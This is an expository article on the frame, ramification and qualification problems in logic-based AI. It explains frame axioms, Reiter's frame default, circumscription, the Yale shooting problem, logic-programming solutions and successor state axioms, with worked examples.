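# The frame and ramification problems in predicting the indirect effects of actions

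## Actions, fluents and frame axioms

The frame problem is the difficulty of describing what an action leaves unchanged without listing every non-effect separately. The ramification problem is the difficulty of deriving the changes an action causes only indirectly, through some further law. Both come from logic-based artificial intelligence, in which researchers write a program's knowledge as formulas and the program reasons by deduction. Anyone predicting the outcome of a plan meets both difficulties in some form, because the outcome includes everything that holds at the end, most of which was already true at the start.

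John McCarthy wanted a program, which he called the Advice Taker, that would decide what to do by reasoning from sentences. His *Situations, actions, and causal laws* (1963) set out a first formal theory of situations and actions for it. McCarthy and Hayes replaced that theory with a fuller one in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). While working through a small example about a telephone call, they encountered the frame problem and named it.

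Their formalism, the situation calculus, is still in use. Claßen and Liu (2026), in *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression*, call it widely studied. They describe its central task as projection, which means working out whether a statement will be true after an action, given a description of the current state and axioms for what actions do.

### The situation calculus

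McCarthy and Hayes define a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, so a reasoner starts with some facts about it and deduces more, about that situation or later ones. Some situations are hypothetical. For example, if Mr Smith is offered $250 for his car, he can deduce enough about the situation in which he accepts to decide against selling, even though much about that situation, such as his state of mind, remains undetermined.

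A fluent is a property of the world that can change over time, such as "it is raining in Paris" or "the lamp is on". Formally, it is a function that takes a situation and returns a value, in the simplest case true or false. For example, raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s, and it may be false at x in another situation.

Actions lead from one situation to the next. The expression result(p, a, s) stands for the situation after person p carries out action a in situation s. Many current authors write do(a, s) instead, and treat a situation as the sequence of actions performed since the start. For example, in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026) write do(unlock(D, 10), S₀) for the situation after someone unlocks door D at time 10 in the initial situation S₀. The choice of notation matters little for the frame problem.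 Both expressions can be nested to describe the end of a long plan, so do(a₃, do(a₂, do(a₁, s))) is the situation after actions a₁, a₂ and a₃ are performed in that order, starting in s.

What remains is to connect actions with fluents, and an effect axiom does this. It is a formula stating what an action changes. McCarthy and Hayes's first example concerns opening a safe with a key. With the names of the variables spelled out, it is:

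has(p, key, s) ∧ fits(key, safe) ∧ at(p, safe, s) → open(safe, result(p, opens(safe, key), s))

The formula means that if, in situation s, a person has a key, the key fits a certain safe, and the person is at that safe, then the safe is open in the situation that results when the person opens it with the key. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then".

The condition that the key fits the safe has no s, so the formalism treats it as fixed. Having the key and being at the safe each have an s, so they can change, and they must be true in the situation in which the person acts.

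### The telephone call that would not go through

McCarthy and Hayes next took a plan with two steps. Person p wants to talk to person q, so p looks up q's number in the telephone book and then dials it. In the initial situation s₀, p has a telephone book and a telephone, the book lists q, and q is at home. There are two laws:

- If p has the book and the book lists q, then after looking q up, p knows q's number.
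- If q is at home and p has a telephone, then after dialling q's number, p is in conversation with q.

The dialling happens in the situation after the first step, s₁ = result(p, lookup(q, Phone-book), s₀), so the conditions of the dialling law have to be true in s₁. These premises can look sufficient because a person would draw the conclusion without noticing the inference.

| What the dialling law needs | What the premises supply |
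|---|---|
| In s₁, p knows the number to dial | This follows from the law about looking up |
| The object in p's possession is a telephone | A premise that does not depend on the situation |
| In s₁, p has the telephone | Only that p has it in s₀ |
| In s₁, q is at home | Only that q is at home in s₀ |

The proof stops at the gap in the last two rows because no premise connects having a telephone before consulting a telephone book with having it afterwards. In classical logic, a conclusion follows only if it is true in every case that satisfies the premises. These premises are satisfied even in a case where telephones vanish whenever someone opens a telephone book.

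Two further formulas close the gap:

has(p, x, s) → has(p, x, result(p, lookup(q, Phone-book), s))

at(q, y, s) → at(q, y, result(p, lookup(q, Phone-book), s))

The first means that whatever p has before looking up a number, p still has afterward. The second means that q is still where q was before the lookup. Each is a frame axiom, a formula used to state that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes added both to a revised version of the law about looking up numbers, and the proof then went through, though they called the additions "quite ad hoc".

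The same problem arises in a smaller example, without telephones or two-step plans. In Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Alice is in a room, Bob is not, and Bob enters. The effect axiom that anyone who enters is in the room afterwards implies that Bob is now in the room, but not that Alice still is. Nor does it imply that Carol, if she was outside to begin with, is still outside. The formalization therefore has to carry forward facts about who is absent as well as who is present.

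### Counting the axioms

Frame axioms are a nuisance because so many may be needed. McCarthy and Hayes observed that with n actions and m fluents, one might have to write down mn of them, one for each pairing of an action with a fluent.

A modest household robot might have 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, which makes 100,000 pairs of an action and a fluent. If each action changes five fluents, a generous estimate for something like picking up a cup, then 500 pairs need effect axioms and the other 99,500 need frame axioms. Over 99 per cent of the axioms would therefore state that an action leaves a fluent unchanged, for example that opening the fridge does not move the sofa. Adding a new action could require 1,000 more axioms, and adding a new fluent could require 100.

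The figure is an upper limit, since one well-chosen formula can sometimes cover many cases (the first telephone axiom covers every object p might own). Even 100,000 sentences take up very little room on a modern computer. The main objection was always that somebody has to think of them all and get them right, and that the program has to use them. Tracking 1,000 fluents through a plan of ten actions takes about 10,000 small inferences, nearly all of which show only that a fluent has not changed.

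People usually describe an action by saying only what it changes. In *Reasoning about Action and Change*, Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) give the example of ten light bulbs, which have 1,024 possible combinations of on and off. Someone explaining a switch would mention only the bulb it controls and assume the listener understands that the other nine stay as they are. The same shorthand is also desirable in law, where Kalala and colleagues note that paying a fine should settle one obligation without affecting unrelated contracts.

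The frame problem gets its name from a proposal of this kind by McCarthy and Hayes. They suggested declaring a number of fluents as attached to a "frame" and then describing an action by naming the fluents it changes, with all the others presumed unchanged. They had in mind the assignment statement of a programming language. When a program sets the variable for p's location to a new value, every other variable keeps its old value, and the programmer doesn't have to say so. (The name soon took on other meanings. Raphael (1970), in *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems*, explained it as the difficulty of maintaining an appropriate "frame of reference" at each stage of solving a problem.) McCarthy and Hayes also saw a problem with their proposal, which they did not pursue. Parts of a situation that change independently in some circumstances depend on each other in others.

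### Why classical logic cannot add "and nothing else changes"

One cannot replace the 99,500 frame axioms with a single sentence stating that nothing changes except what the effect axioms mention, because classical logic is monotonic. In a monotonic logic, anything that follows from a set of formulas T still follows when any formula A is added to T.

Classical logic has this property because a conclusion follows from T if it is true in every case that satisfies T. Adding A can only rule out some of those cases, so the conclusion is still true in the rest. This suits mathematics, where no later discovery should undo a proof.

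Suppose a logic let us conclude that Alice is still in the room after Bob comes in, because nothing in the few facts given suggests otherwise. If we then learn that Alice left by the back door as Bob came in, we have to withdraw that conclusion. A monotonic logic never withdraws a conclusion when facts are added, so it could not have allowed this one in the first place. The assumption that nothing else changes reflects the limits of what we have written down, so it must be open to revision when we write down more.

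One option is to assert the non-effect without exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has an example with two actions, painting and moving, and a frame axiom stating that moving an object never changes its colour. The axiom fails when an object is moved into a pot of paint. Adding a second axiom for that case makes a red chair moved into blue paint both red (by the old axiom) and blue (by the new one). If a chair can have only one colour, the axioms now contradict each other, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Whoever writes the axioms has to add the exception to the old axiom, and do the same for each further exception.

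This complaint about effort and fragility does not show that frame axioms fail. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* points out, explicit frame axioms in ordinary monotonic logic do solve the purely logical problem, and researchers have carried the method through for quite complex domains. They lacked a short method that would reach the same conclusions and survive the discovery of an exception. One candidate is a default, a rule that allows a conclusion unless something known contradicts it.

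### Three problems in one cupboard

The frame problem has two close relatives, and writers outside the field often run them together.

The frame problem is how to represent what an action leaves unchanged without writing out every frame axiom. For example, a program that plans to type "cat" must be able to conclude that the "c" stays on the screen after it types the "a".

The ramification problem is how to represent and derive the indirect effects of an action, which are changes that follow from a direct effect through some other law. If you walk into a room, the direct effect is that you are in the room, and one indirect effect is that your shirt is in the room too.

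The qualification problem is the impossibility of listing every condition an action needs to have its usual effect. McCarthy's example was the rule that turning the ignition key starts the car, which has endless exceptions. He and Hayes had already met the problem in 1969, in their example of a telephone call.

The frame, ramification and qualification problems all arise when a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, an example philosophers have used for their own version of the frame problem. Suppose there is a spoon in the cup and a teapot beside it on the shelf. The direct effect of the action is that the robot now holds the cup. The frame problem concerns what stays the same, such as the teapot still being on the shelf, brown and empty. The spoon has also left the cupboard, which is a ramification, an indirect effect that the description of the action doesn't mention. The qualification problem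 concerns the conditions for the action to succeed. The robot can take out the cup only if the door is unlocked, the handle holds, nobody has glued the cup to the shelf, and so on indefinitely.

The example also shows why we cannot deal with the first two problems separately. McCarthy and Hayes give a law for the fluent "in": if x is in y, and y is in z, then x is in z. If being in the robot's hand counts as a case of "in", the law implies that the spoon is in the hand along with the cup, but only if the spoon is still in the cup *after* the action. We know only that it was there before, so we have to carry that fact forward, as with the telephone, without also carrying forward the fact that the spoon is in the cupboard, which was just as true beforehand. The law about "in" doesn't determine which of the two facts to keep, since it would also hold if the spoon had dropped out of the cup and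 stayed on the shelf. A blanket rule that things stay as they are will therefore get the spoon wrong unless something else determines which facts to drop.

From the late 1970s, philosophers including Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor adopted the name "frame problem" for the broader problem of how a mind with a vast number of beliefs can tell which are relevant to what it is doing without checking them all.

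## Inertia as a default rule

Inertia is the assumption that a fluent keeps its value unless there is a known reason for it to change. People rely on it all the time. Kautz, in *The Logic of Persistence*, gives the example of sitting in his office and inferring that his car is in the parking lot, because he left it there that morning. A single general rule of inertia would replace all 99,500 frame axioms in the household robot's domain description. The rule has to be a default, because we must be able to withdraw its conclusions when we learn more.

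The first default rule for the frame problem dates from 1971. Sandewall (2008) recalls in *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning* that he extended first-order logic with an operator, "Unless", to express it. Under his rule, an object that has a property still has it after an action, unless one can prove that the property ends. Reiter (1978), in *On Reasoning by Default*, grouped this rule with other inferences from missing information, such as concluding that an airline has no direct flight from Vancouver to New York because its schedule lists none. Reiter linked the rule for actions to STRIPS, an early planning program that listed the facts each action added and deleted, and left all other facts unchanged.

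### Reiter's frame default

Reiter went on to build a general logic for such rules, default logic. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, describes conclusions drawn by default as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn. A default has three parts, which we can write on one line:

A : M B / C

It means that if we have derived A, and we can assume B without contradicting anything else we can derive, then we may conclude C. The letter M stands for "it is consistent to assume". The frame default, which Reiter published in 1980, has this form:

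R(x, s) : M R(x, f(x, s)) / R(x, f(x, s))

Here f(x, s) is the situation that results from applying action f to object x in situation s. If x has property R in s, and we can consistently assume that x will still have R after the action, then we conclude that it will. R can be any property and f any action, so this pattern replaces a separate frame axiom for each pair of property and action.

The meaning of a default is circular because which defaults apply depends on what we can derive, and that depends on which defaults apply. Reiter avoided this problem by testing a complete candidate set of beliefs, E. The test discards every default whose assumption contradicts E, then uses the others as ordinary inference rules to derive everything that follows from the axioms. If the result is exactly E, then E is an extension, meaning a stable set of beliefs for someone who accepts those axioms and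 defaults.

Some theories have more than one extension. In a standard example, one default makes Quakers pacifists and another makes Republicans non-pacifists. Richard Nixon was both, so he is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. On a cautious reading, a conclusion follows only if it belongs to every extension, so nothing follows about Nixon's pacifism.

Lifschitz applies the frame default to Alice, Bob and Carol. With subscript 0 for the moment before Bob enters and 1 for the moment after, he uses one default for people in the room and another for people outside it:

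In₀(x) : M In₁(x) / In₁(x)

¬In₀(x) : M ¬In₁(x) / ¬In₁(x)

- Alice was in the room. Nothing contradicts her still being there, so we conclude that she is.
- Carol was outside. Nothing contradicts her still being outside, so we conclude that she is.
- Bob was outside too, but the law that anyone who enters is in the room afterwards puts him inside. The assumption that he stayed outside contradicts this, so the default doesn't apply to him.

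The default theory has one extension, in which Alice and Bob are in the room and Carol is outside it. If we then learn that Alice left by the back door as Bob came in, we add that fact. The default no longer applies to her, so we no longer conclude that she is in the room. We don't have to edit an axiom, whereas we did when the red chair went into the blue paint.

Reiter didn't try the default on any particular domain. In 1980, according to Lifschitz, one could say only that it looked promising.

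### Circumscription

McCarthy used a different method. In *Circumscription*, he set out to formalize the way people jump to the conclusion that the only objects with a certain property are the ones they can show to have it. His method keeps the rules of classical logic but considers only some models of the axioms, where a model is a complete way for things to be that satisfies every axiom. Circumscribing a predicate means keeping only the models in which it is true of as little as possible.

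McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, used a single predicate, ab, for whatever is abnormal, and one of his applications was the frame problem. If holds(f, s) means that fluent f is true in situation s, inertia becomes:

holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, do(a, s))

That is, if f is true, and there is nothing abnormal about f when action a takes place in s, then f is still true afterwards. The formula is useless by itself, because for all we know every fluent is abnormal on every occasion. Circumscription removes that possibility as far as the axioms allow. Writing A(ab, holds) for all the axioms joined together, it adds this formula:

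∀ab′ ∀holds′ [A(ab′, holds′) ∧ ∀z (ab′(z) → ab(z)) → ∀z (ab(z) → ab′(z))]

Here z stands for a triple of a fluent, an action and a situation. The formula means that no alternative to ab satisfies the axioms while holding for only a proper subset of the triples for which ab holds.

Minimizing abnormality eliminates a model only if another model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. If neither model's abnormalities include all of the other's, neither rules out the other, even if one has fewer abnormalities. The method is therefore inaccurately described, as it often is, as preferring the models with the fewest abnormalities.

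McCarthy tried the method on a world of blocks that someone can move and paint. He hoped the theory would imply that painting a block does not move any blocks and that moving a block does not change any colours. Lifschitz reports that it did not, because the theory had unintended minimal models. A much smaller example made the reason clear.

### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, imagined a person and a gun. (Later writers named the victim Fred, and some made him a turkey.) Someone loads the gun, waits, and shoots Fred. If S₀ is the initial situation, then S₁ = do(load, S₀), S₂ = do(wait, S₁) and S₃ = do(shoot, S₂). There are four axioms, and the last three apply to every situation s:

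1. holds(alive, S₀)
2. holds(loaded, do(load, s))
3. holds(loaded, s) → ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ holds(dead, do(shoot, s))
4. holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, do(a, s))

Under the first three axioms, Fred is alive at the start, loading the gun makes it loaded, and shooting it when it is loaded kills Fred and is abnormal with respect to his staying alive. The fourth axiom is inertia. No axiom gives waiting any effect, so we expect the gun to stay loaded and Fred to be dead in S₃.

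Circumscribing ab leaves two kinds of model:

| | Intended model | Model in which the gun unloads itself |
|---|---|---|
| S₀, at the start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| S₁, after loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| S₂, after waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| S₃, after shooting | Fred dead, gun loaded | Fred alive |
| Abnormalities | ab(alive, shoot, S₂) | ab(loaded, wait, S₁) |

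(The axioms don't settle whether the gun is loaded in S₀. It is still loaded after the shot in the intended model because no axiom makes shooting unload it.)

Both models are minimal. Each has one abnormality, and the two abnormalities are different, so neither model's set contains the other's. Only an empty set would be smaller, and no model has one, because if nothing abnormal happens during the loading or the waiting, the gun is still loaded in S₂ and axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal. Counting abnormalities would not separate the models either.

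Minimization does exclude some strange models, such as one in which Fred drops dead during the wait and the gun stays loaded. Turner (1998) points out in *Causal Action Theories and Satisfiability Planning* that axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal even when Fred is already dead. This model therefore has two abnormalities, ab(alive, wait, S₁) and ab(alive, shoot, S₂). The intended model has only the second, so this model isn't minimal.

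The circumscribed theory entails only what is true in all the minimal models. We can conclude that Fred is alive in S₁ and S₂ and that the gun is loaded in S₁, but we can't conclude whether Fred is alive in S₃.

Hanks and McDermott traced the difficulty to the order in which one makes assumptions. If we work forward in time, we first assume that waiting is normal for the gun. The gun is then still loaded in S₂, so the shot is abnormal for Fred. If we work backward, we first assume that the shot is normal for Fred. By axiom 3, the gun was then not loaded in S₂, and since it was loaded in S₁, something abnormal happened to it during the wait. People reason forward here without noticing, but nothing in circumscription favours that order.

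They found the same pair of outcomes in default logic and in a nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had helped develop, and concluded that all three logics were inherently unable to represent this kind of reasoning. McCarthy, who had seen an earlier report of theirs, wrote in his *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986) that he was surprised they drew such general conclusions from so little evidence. He thought that revised axioms might handle the problem in all three logics, perhaps by treating causes as objects.

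Turner's diagnosis is narrower than Hanks and McDermott's. The circumscribed theory minimizes change over all situations together, so an abnormality at one moment can offset the absence of one at another. This is a reason not to minimize change globally, but it does not show that minimizing change must fail.

### Later changes or fewer causes

One repair is to define minimal models so that changes come as late as possible. Kautz gave an exact version, using "clipping" to mean a fluent's ceasing to be true. Model M₁ is at least as good as model M₂ if every clipping in M₁ either also occurs in M₂ or comes later than some clipping in M₂ that M₁ lacks. In the intended model of the shooting, Fred dies at the shot, which is later than when the gun spontaneously becomes unloaded in the rival model. The intended model is therefore at least as good as its rival. The rival is not as good as the intended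 model, because the intended model has no clipping before the gun becomes unloaded in the rival. The definition therefore prefers the intended model.

Kautz also found the counterexample. Suppose he parks his car in the morning and later learns that it is gone. Delaying the change as long as possible implies that the car was there until just before he found out, although a thief could equally well have taken it five minutes after he parked. The evidence shows only that the car disappeared at some point in between. Kautz concluded that his method often works because causes come before their effects, but that a proper treatment needs a richer theory of causation.

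Delaying changes gives the wrong answer in a similar case, the "murder mystery" that Baker and Ginsberg describe in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*. Fred is alive, someone shoots him and then waits, and Fred is dead at the end. Nobody knows whether the gun was loaded. We would infer that it was, but delaying changes implies that Fred survived the shot and died for no reason during the wait. Preferring early changes would place his death at the shot, though Baker and Ginsberg note that one still cannot conclude that the gun was loaded.

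Hanks and McDermott saw delay as a possible answer for their example, though they noted that after several years of waiting one could reasonably assume the gun was no longer loaded. More fundamentally, they objected that if we have to find a special ordering to get the right answer, then the ordering is the real theory of the reasoning, and expressing it as a circumscription axiom explains nothing further.

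Minimizing causes instead of changes avoids the dependence on time. Lifschitz (1987), in *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, stated the causal connections between actions and changes as axioms, and found that simple forms of circumscription were then enough for both the shooting and a world of movable, paintable blocks. In Baker and Ginsberg's notation, the causes in the shooting example are:

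causes(load, loaded, true)

causes(shoot, alive, false)

Another axiom allows a fluent to change only when an action that causes the change occurs, and the shot works only if the gun is loaded. We then minimize "causes". If the gun became unloaded during the wait, we would have to add causes(wait, loaded, false) to the list of causal facts. The longer list contains the shorter one, so that model is not minimal.

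The exchange that undermined the original theory is impossible here, because "shooting kills" is a general fact that stays on the list of causes even if this particular shot misfires. Explaining Fred's survival therefore adds a cause to the list without removing one. The method also solves the murder mystery, because a loaded gun is the only explanation of Fred's death that requires no new cause. This bears out McCarthy's guess about revised axioms. Hanks and McDermott's complaint also has less force against this method, because anyone who can describe shooting at all knows that it causes death. The method had trouble with indirect effects, however, because the person writing the axioms had usually not listed a cause for them.

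Baker and Ginsberg attached abnormality to states instead. A state is a list of fluent values, such as [alive, loaded], regardless of which actions led to it. Their axioms ensure that every consistent state has a matching situation, so shooting is abnormal for "alive" in the state [alive, loaded] in every model, even one in which nobody in the story fires a loaded gun. If the gun unloads itself, that adds an abnormality without removing one. This gives the right answer for both the shooting and the murder mystery, but the user has to supply a set of fluents that describes each state completely.

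### The frame default returns

By 1987 the frame default looked like a failure. Lifschitz's history of it makes an observation that many people had missed, which is that Hanks and McDermott's 1986 paper did not use it. When they translated their example into default logic, they kept McCarthy's abnormality predicate and wrote:

: M ¬ab(f, a, s) / ¬ab(f, a, s)

This default has no premise, and it means that anything is normal if we can consistently assume so. It expresses the minimization of abnormality in Reiter's notation. An argument against it is not necessarily an argument against Reiter's own rule. Sandewall writes that Hanks and McDermott used Reiter's formulation. Their printed paper does not support this, but Kautz's summary of their longer 1985 report describes a default much closer to Reiter's.

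Whether the frame default handles the shooting depends on how we write the law about guns. Suppose we write it as a classical implication, so that if the gun is loaded in S₂, Fred is not alive in S₃. An implication can also be used in reverse. If we apply the frame default to Fred first, we conclude that he is alive in S₃, and it follows that the gun was not loaded in S₂. We then can't apply the default to the gun during the wait, because that would require assuming the gun is still loaded in S₂. These beliefs pass Reiter's test, so we again have two extensions.

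Now suppose we write the law as a one-way rule that lets us derive "Fred is not alive in S₃" from "the gun is loaded in S₂". We can no longer infer anything about the gun from Fred's survival. Nothing contradicts the assumption that the gun stays loaded, so we conclude that it does and use the rule to derive Fred's death, which leaves only the intended extension.

Sandewall describes another solution, which Paul Morris proposed in 1987. Morris's default lets a fluent persist unless one can prove an abnormality, which is essentially Sandewall's 1971 rule. It works for a similar reason. Failing to prove an abnormality adds no premise from which to reason backward.

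One-way rules were already common in logic programming. A Prolog program consists of rules that derive a conclusion from conditions, and a condition may require that the program fail to derive a particular statement. In 1987 researchers noticed that a rule with such a condition is a default in Reiter's sense. Prolog had been a partial implementation of default logic since before Reiter published it, though Lifschitz remarks that nobody had thought of using it that way.

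Here is Lifschitz's program for the room, with Carol added and with the names "was_in" and "is_in" for being in the room before and after Bob enters:

```
was_in(alice). -was_in(bob). -was_in(carol). enters(bob).
is_in(P) :- enters(P).
is_in(P) :- was_in(P), not -is_in(P).
-is_in(P) :- -was_in(P), not is_in(P).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", a minus sign means "false", and "not" means that the program cannot derive what follows. The top line gives the facts, and the next line gives the effect of entering. The last two lines give the frame default for people inside the room and for people outside it. These rules imply that Alice and Bob are in the room and Carol is not.

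We can write the shooting in the same way, starting just after someone has loaded the gun:

```
alive(1). loaded(1).
alive(2) :- alive(1), not -alive(2).
loaded(2) :- loaded(1), not -loaded(2).
-alive(3) :- loaded(2).
alive(3) :- alive(2), not -alive(3).
```

No rule has "-loaded(2)" as its conclusion, so the program cannot derive that the gun is unloaded. The gun stays loaded, and the fourth line makes Fred dead at moment 3. The last line would keep him alive, but it doesn't apply because the program has derived the opposite.

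Prolog handles programs with several extensions poorly. Given the two rules "p if not q" and "q if not p", it runs until it is out of memory. In the late 1990s, researchers built answer set solvers by adapting techniques from satisfiability solvers, which search for assignments of true and false that satisfy a large formula. An answer set is the part of an extension that consists of simple statements and their negations. A solver such as clingo can list every answer set of a program, and for those two rules it returns one with p and one with q. Using such solvers to represent knowledge and search for solutions is now a separate field called answer set programming.

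By 2001 the frame default was part of a practical system, the RCS Advisor. The RCS, or Reaction Control System, maneuvered the Space Shuttle in space, and the program checked whether the crew could still maneuver after several parts had failed. One of its rules carries the value on a wire forward from one moment to the next, unless the program can derive that the value has changed. This rule has the same form as the one that keeps Alice in the room. Explanation closure, a rival method, requires a complete list of what could change each fluent. Lifschitz explains that it would have been hard to use here because flipping a switch had so many indirect effects.

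### What inertia takes for granted

In simple domains, the frame default guarantees that every fluent has exactly one value after each action. This holds when every fluent starts with a value, one-way laws specify what each action changes, and the conditions of those laws depend only on the situation before the action. It also requires that no two laws give a fluent opposite values at the same moment. Either a law sets the fluent's new value, or the default carries the old one forward. We can repeat this for a plan of any length, and adding a fluent that no action affects requires no new laws.

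The guarantee covers what follows from the domain description. The truth of the predictions depends on whether the description mentions everything that matters. Reiter made this point about the flight schedule. If we don't know whether the airline flies directly from Vancouver to Chicago, we have no right to conclude that it doesn't just because the schedule lists no such flight. Likewise, if we don't know whether anyone else has a key to the room, the lack of a law about other keyholders is poor evidence that Alice is still inside.

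McCarthy's 1984 paper distinguished several uses of this kind of reasoning, two of which apply to inertia. The first is as a convention of communication. If you order a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top, you can refuse to pay even though you never said that the bird could fly. If the bird was a penguin, you should have said so. Inertia works the same way in a puzzle, where the author is supposed to mention it if Alice leaves. The second use is as a conjecture about the world. Nobody has promised to tell a household robot about every change in the kitchen, so its belief that the cup is still on the table is a conjecture, and how reliable it is depends on who else is at home and might move the cup.

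The frame default also assumes that a fluent persists whether a minute or a decade has passed, although a gun loaded ten years ago is less likely to still be loaded than one loaded just now. In his notes on Hanks and McDermott's report, McCarthy suggested including what we know about duration in the description itself. For example, a description of night should include that it lasts until dawn, so that dawn doesn't have to count as an abnormality. This helps where we know the duration, but we seldom know when a parked car will be stolen. The method also presupposes a choice of fluents that tend to persist, and Jerry Fodor argued that making this choice is the real difficulty.

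Indirect effects are exceptions to inertia, so the default needs further laws to predict them. For example, one law is needed to infer that when a cup is moved, the spoon in it moves too. *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem* (Lifschitz 2012) gives a similar example, in which Bob goes into a room and the cell phone he is carrying ends up there as well.

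## Complete lists of causes

Under the frame default, a fluent keeps its value as long as nothing known contradicts this. Another approach starts with a list of everything that can change the fluent. If none of those things happened, classical logic is enough to prove that the fluent has kept its value.

*Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (Schubert, 1990) describes a room containing a man, a robot and a cat. The man walks across the room while the robot picks up a box with the cat in it and carries it elsewhere. We can prove that the cat is still the same colour because only painting or dyeing could have changed its colour, only the man or the robot could have done either, and neither did. The proof doesn't need a frame axiom stating that walking and carrying leave colours unchanged. That axiom would be false in a busier room, since somebody else might paint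 the cat during the walk.

The premise about painting and dyeing is an explanation closure axiom, a formula that lists every action that could explain a given change. Schubert introduced the term and credited the method to Andrew Haas, who had proposed it in 1987 for a world in which a single agent does one thing at a time. For the room with Alice, Bob and Carol, Lifschitz gives two such axioms:

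¬In₀(x) ∧ In₁(x) → Enter(x)

¬(In₀(x) ∧ ¬In₁(x))

By the first axiom, anyone who was outside and is now inside must have entered. By the second, no one can go from inside to outside, because this small domain has no action for leaving. So if only Bob entered, Carol is still outside and Alice is still inside.

Closure axioms are shorter than frame axioms because few actions change any given fluent, whereas any given action leaves most fluents unchanged. Schubert also thought them natural, since people can usually explain a familiar change immediately. Wet grass, for example, has few likely causes other than rain, a sprinkler, dew or melting snow.

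### Deriving a successor state axiom

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, combined the effect axioms and closure axioms for each fluent into a single formula, its successor state axiom. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, derives one for a university's student records. The fluent enrolled(p, c, s) is true if student p is enrolled in course c in situation s. Two actions affect it, and each has an effect axiom:

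enrolled(p, c, do(register(p, c), s))

¬enrolled(p, c, do(drop(p, c), s))

We first rewrite these with a variable, a, that stands for any action:

a = register(p, c) → enrolled(p, c, do(a, s))

a = drop(p, c) → ¬enrolled(p, c, do(a, s))

This adds no information. The next step does, because it assumes that the effect axioms cover every way of becoming enrolled or ceasing to be enrolled:

¬enrolled(p, c, s) ∧ enrolled(p, c, do(a, s)) → a = register(p, c)

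enrolled(p, c, s) ∧ ¬enrolled(p, c, do(a, s)) → a = drop(p, c)

At this university nobody is ever expelled and no course is ever cancelled. Together, the last four formulas are equivalent to one, in which ≡ means "if and only if" and ∨ means "or":

enrolled(p, c, do(a, s)) ≡ a = register(p, c) ∨ (enrolled(p, c, s) ∧ a ≠ drop(p, c))

A student is enrolled in a course after an action if the action was registering for the course, or if the student was already enrolled and the action was not dropping it.

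| Action | If enrolled before | If not enrolled before |
|---|---|---|
| register(p, c) | Enrolled | Enrolled |
| drop(p, c) | Not enrolled | Not enrolled |
| Any other action | Enrolled | Not enrolled |

The bottom row replaces all the frame axioms for this fluent. It covers every action in the domain, including changing a grade or registering a different student, because the variable a ranges over all of them.

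The general form is:

F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

F is a fluent, written here without its object arguments. The formula γ⁺(a, s) gives all the conditions under which the action a makes F true, and γ⁻(a, s) gives all those under which it makes F false. For enrolment, γ⁺ is a = register(p, c) and γ⁻ is a = drop(p, c).

The derivation uses four premises:

1. γ⁺(a, s) → F(do(a, s))
2. γ⁻(a, s) → ¬F(do(a, s))
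3. ¬F(s) ∧ F(do(a, s)) → γ⁺(a, s)
4. F(s) ∧ ¬F(do(a, s)) → γ⁻(a, s)

The first two premises are the effect axioms, and the last two are the closure axioms. Suppose F is true after the action. By premise 2, γ⁻ was false. If F was already true, then F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s) holds. If F was not already true, premise 3 gives γ⁺(a, s). Either way, the right-hand side of the axiom holds.

Now suppose the right-hand side holds. If γ⁺(a, s) is true, premise 1 makes F true after the action. Otherwise, F was true before the action and γ⁻(a, s) is false, so F remains true by premise 4.

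The conditions can mention the situation as well as the action. For example, Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, give an axiom for when an object is broken. An object is broken after an action if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, if the action was a bomb exploding next to it, or if it was already broken and the action was not repairing it.

### The shooting again

The Yale shooting problem, in which circumscription could not establish whether Fred dies, is easy with successor state axioms. In the version with loading, waiting and shooting, no action unloads the gun or brings Fred back to life, so the axioms are:

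loaded(do(a, s)) ≡ a = load ∨ loaded(s)

alive(do(a, s)) ≡ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))

The gun is loaded after the loading, so the first axiom implies that it is still loaded after the wait. The second axiom then implies that Fred is dead after the shot. This is true in every model of the axioms. A model in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait violates the first axiom, so we don't need a way of preferring one model to another.

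The drawback is that we cannot withdraw the conclusion. If we learn that somebody took the bullets out during the wait, the new fact contradicts the axiom for "loaded", and we have to rewrite the axiom, which we would not have to do with the frame default.

On the other hand, an explicit list of causes works better under some kinds of ignorance. Suppose a robot drops a cup and we don't know whether the cup is fragile. Schubert points out that circumscription and default logic would predict that the cup stays whole, because that is the smaller change, and might lead us to conclude that it was not fragile. The axiom for being broken implies only what we are entitled to conclude, which is that the cup is now broken if and only if it is fragile or was already broken.

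### Counting again

Reiter's method requires one successor state axiom for each fluent and one precondition axiom for each action, stating when the action is possible. The household robot with 1,000 fluents and 100 actions therefore needs 1,100 axioms. Using frame axioms instead could require 200,000, because each of the 100,000 action-fluent pairs may need one axiom for when the fluent stays true and another for when it stays false.

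The 1,100 figure excludes the axioms stating that different action names stand for different actions. With 100 actions, these axioms must distinguish 4,950 pairs of names, but a program can generate the axioms from a list of the names.

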